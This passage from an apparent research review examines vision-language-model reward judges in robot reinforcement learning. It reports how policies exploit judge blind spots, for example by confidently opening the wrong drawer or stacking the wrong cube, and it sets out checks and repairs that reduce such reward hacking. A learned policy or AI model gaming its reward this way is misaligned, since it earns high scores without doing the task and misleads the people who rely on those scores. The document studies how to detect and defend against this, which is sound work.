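All three predictions were correct. In the first layout, training on the ground truth eliminated the wrong stacks, so the task was learnable. In the other two layouts, training with Robometer raised success to 88% and 84%. Swapping the positions of two cubes changed the reward from harmful to useful, even though the judge, instruction and starting policy stayed the same.

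The predictions depended on knowing which outcomes compete. In the second layout, wrong stacks scored 0.52 on average, well above the 0.34 average for all attempts. The comparison used for the drawer would have predicted more wrong stacks, but they disappeared. In the mixed layout, applying the rule separately to each colour of decoy would also have given a wrong prediction for the near-red one, because the policy chose one position for both colours and Robometer's very low scores for blue stacks determined which position it learned. Luo and colleagues identified the competing outcomes from the starting policy's attempts before training, but this may be hard to do on a messier task.

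### A check before training

The rule needs only attempts by the starting policy, so a laboratory can apply it before spending anything on RL:

1. Run the starting policy on a set of test trials.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score the attempts with the judge.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they compete with. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

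Luo and colleagues applied the check to nine combinations of task, starting policy and reward, including two with the repaired reward described below. It gave a warning for five, and those were the only five in which training with the judge produced more wrong-object failures than training with the ground truth. They made seven of the nine predictions before training.

The check was right in all nine cases, which is encouraging, but the cases overlap heavily. They involve only two simulated tasks, and eight of them use some version of Robometer's output. The check also predicts the direction of a change better than its size. With the second drawer policy, Robometer scored wrong-object failures 0.36 above the average, and they grew by 3.8 points. With the first policy, RoboReward scored them only 0.16 above the average, but they grew by 11.6 points.

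The attempts also have to be labelled. A simulator can do this automatically, but on a real robot a person would have to watch the videos. That is manageable for the 120 to 512 attempts that the check used, but much less so for the 5,040 in each training run. The labels must also include the right kind of failure. A person who recorded only success or failure would get the reassuring AUROC of 0.850 and miss the problem. The wrong drawer was an easy category to think of because another drawer was in plain view, but a failure that nobody has named would stay hidden among the others.

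### Removing the reward for the wrong object

Luo and colleagues also found a way to repair the reward without labels or retraining the judge. After each attempt, the simulator returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position. It then renders the eight frames again, leaving the robot and the named object as they were, and Robometer scores the new frames. If the robot opened the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer barely open and the middle one still closed.

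On the drawer task, this lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Successes still averaged 0.61. On the stacking task, the score for wrong stacks fell from 0.67 to 0.01. The table shows the results of training on the stacking layout where the ordinary reward had failed.

| Reward | Right drawer | Wrong drawer | Right cube | Wrong cube |
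|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 17% | 14% | 19% | 20% |
| Other objects put back | 31% | 16% | 82% | 0% |
| Frames rendered again, nothing put back | 28% | 26% | 8% | 59% |
| No reward if another object moved | 5% | 6% | not reported | not reported |

The repaired reward worked about as well as the ground truth on the drawer task. The improvement came from putting the objects back, since rendering the frames a second time without moving them did not help (third row). On the real arm, policies trained with the repaired reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the ordinary Robometer policies. Both sets of policies succeeded about equally often.

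The last row shows a simpler rule that failed. It gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm. But in 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, the robot had also nudged another drawer, so the rule removed nearly all the rewards for doing the task correctly.

Two more remedies failed. One was to score each attempt under both instructions and subtract the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer". The difference averaged about −0.07 for successes and +0.02 for wrong-object failures, because naming the top drawer raised the scores of attempts that had opened the middle one. The other was to optimise less. With the second starting policy, stopping after 10 of the 40 rounds limited the rise in wrong-object failures to 0.7 points, but success rose by only 1.1 points.

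The repair is limited to training in simulation, because it is harder to put a real drawer back in a video. It also needs a list of the objects that the instruction refers to, which is not always obvious. To take a cup out of the cabinet, for example, the robot might have to open a drawer that the instruction never mentions, and closing it again before scoring would produce an impossible picture. The repaired reward also can't penalise side effects, because a glass that the robot had knocked over would be upright again in the frames that the judge scores.

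A much simpler judge can work when labels are available. Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier on 384 drawer attempts that the simulator had labelled. When they used it as the reward for the second starting policy, success rose by 15.8 points without an increase in wrong-object failures. Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score gave almost the same result, so adding the large judge brought no measurable benefit. However, the small classifier works for only one task.

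#### Describing the video before reading the instruction

Another approach changes how a general judge arrives at its score. Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *D&A*, suspect that a VLM which knows the instruction tends to assume the robot followed it, so they split the work into separate requests. The VLM first lists the objects in the scene, relevant or not. It then describes what the robot did, using the list and the video but not the instruction. In the final request, it receives the instruction and the description, writes down what success would look like and scores the attempt against that.

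Without the list, the description often left out the object that mattered, and the method's score for ranking attempts (Kendall's tau) fell from 0.626 to 0.457.

A real robot arm had to put the fruit in a bowl. The starting policy kept picking up a toy ice cream cone instead of the banana and succeeded 10% of the time. After about 90 minutes of RL with this judge, it succeeded in every test trial. With TOPReward, which also gave high rewards for the cone, the success rate ended at 5%.

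This is a large difference on the kind of error that Luo and colleagues studied, but it comes from one task, and the two judges used different VLMs. It is also easier to describe the difference between a banana and an ice cream cone than between two neighbouring drawers. Memmel and colleagues acknowledge that written descriptions capture precise spatial relationships poorly, so their method might still fail on the drawer task.

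### Does accuracy predict the result of training?

Several experiments suggest that more accurate judges produce better policies. Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a judge's accuracy and how well the policies trained with it performed. Liang and colleagues found that robots learned faster with versions of Robometer that ranked attempts better. In *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, policies improved least on the tasks where the judges did worst.

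The drawer results are compatible with all of this, because those experiments measured how often the policies succeeded, and Robometer did raise the success rate. By the same measurement, Robometer would have looked like a useful reward on the drawer task, and the change in the remaining failures from harmless fumbling to confidently opening the wrong drawer would have gone unnoticed. On a real robot, opening the wrong drawer could matter much more than fumbling, for example if the drawers held different medicines.

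Overall accuracy is also less informative for comparing judges with different blind spots than for comparing versions of one model, as Lee and colleagues did. Researchers have studied this question more in language models, where *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

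An accuracy score alone cannot show that a reward model will train a good policy. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) relates a reward model's average error on a dataset to the regret of a policy trained with that model, meaning how far the policy falls short of the best possible one. The paper proves that a low enough error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error above zero, there are realistic datasets on which a reward model can meet that level and still produce a policy with high regret. Limiting how far the policy moves from its starting point does not remove the problem.

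Suppose a judge is right about everything except one kind of failure, which it scores as a full success. If that failure makes up 1 in 1,000 test recordings, the judge's average error is 0.001. A policy that learned to fail in this way every time would get the maximum reward without ever doing the task. A stricter limit on the error would catch this judge, but a judge with the same fault could still pass if the failure were rarer in the test data.

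In the drawer task, wrong-object failures made up 14% of the starting policy's attempts, so scoring the judge on them separately would have revealed the problem before training began. The general result is more worrying for failures that appear only after RL has changed the policy, because a check on the starting policy's attempts can't include them.

A judge can also be accurate and teach very little. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove this for language models in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* If a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the current policy is likely to produce, training is extremely slow, even if the model ranks every pair of answers correctly. A less accurate model that spreads its scores more widely can produce a better policy in the same time. In their experiments, training with such a model sometimes worked better than training with the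 ground-truth reward. VICE's classifier likewise outperformed the true reward on the ant task.

Razin and colleagues also prove that the best reward model for one starting policy can be a poor choice for another. There was a related effect in the robot stacking task, where Robometer's usefulness depended on which cube was in the position it favoured. A public benchmark can't measure this, because it uses other policies' attempts in other scenes.

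The accuracy a judge needs also depends on its use. Liang, Lin and colleagues point out that choosing the best of a few recorded attempts requires only that the judge rank them correctly, whereas RL exposes the judge to a policy that keeps changing in response to its scores. They also argue that an improved policy does not prove that the reward tracked the task. For RL, it is therefore more useful to measure the judge's average score for each kind of failure, using attempts by the policy it will train.
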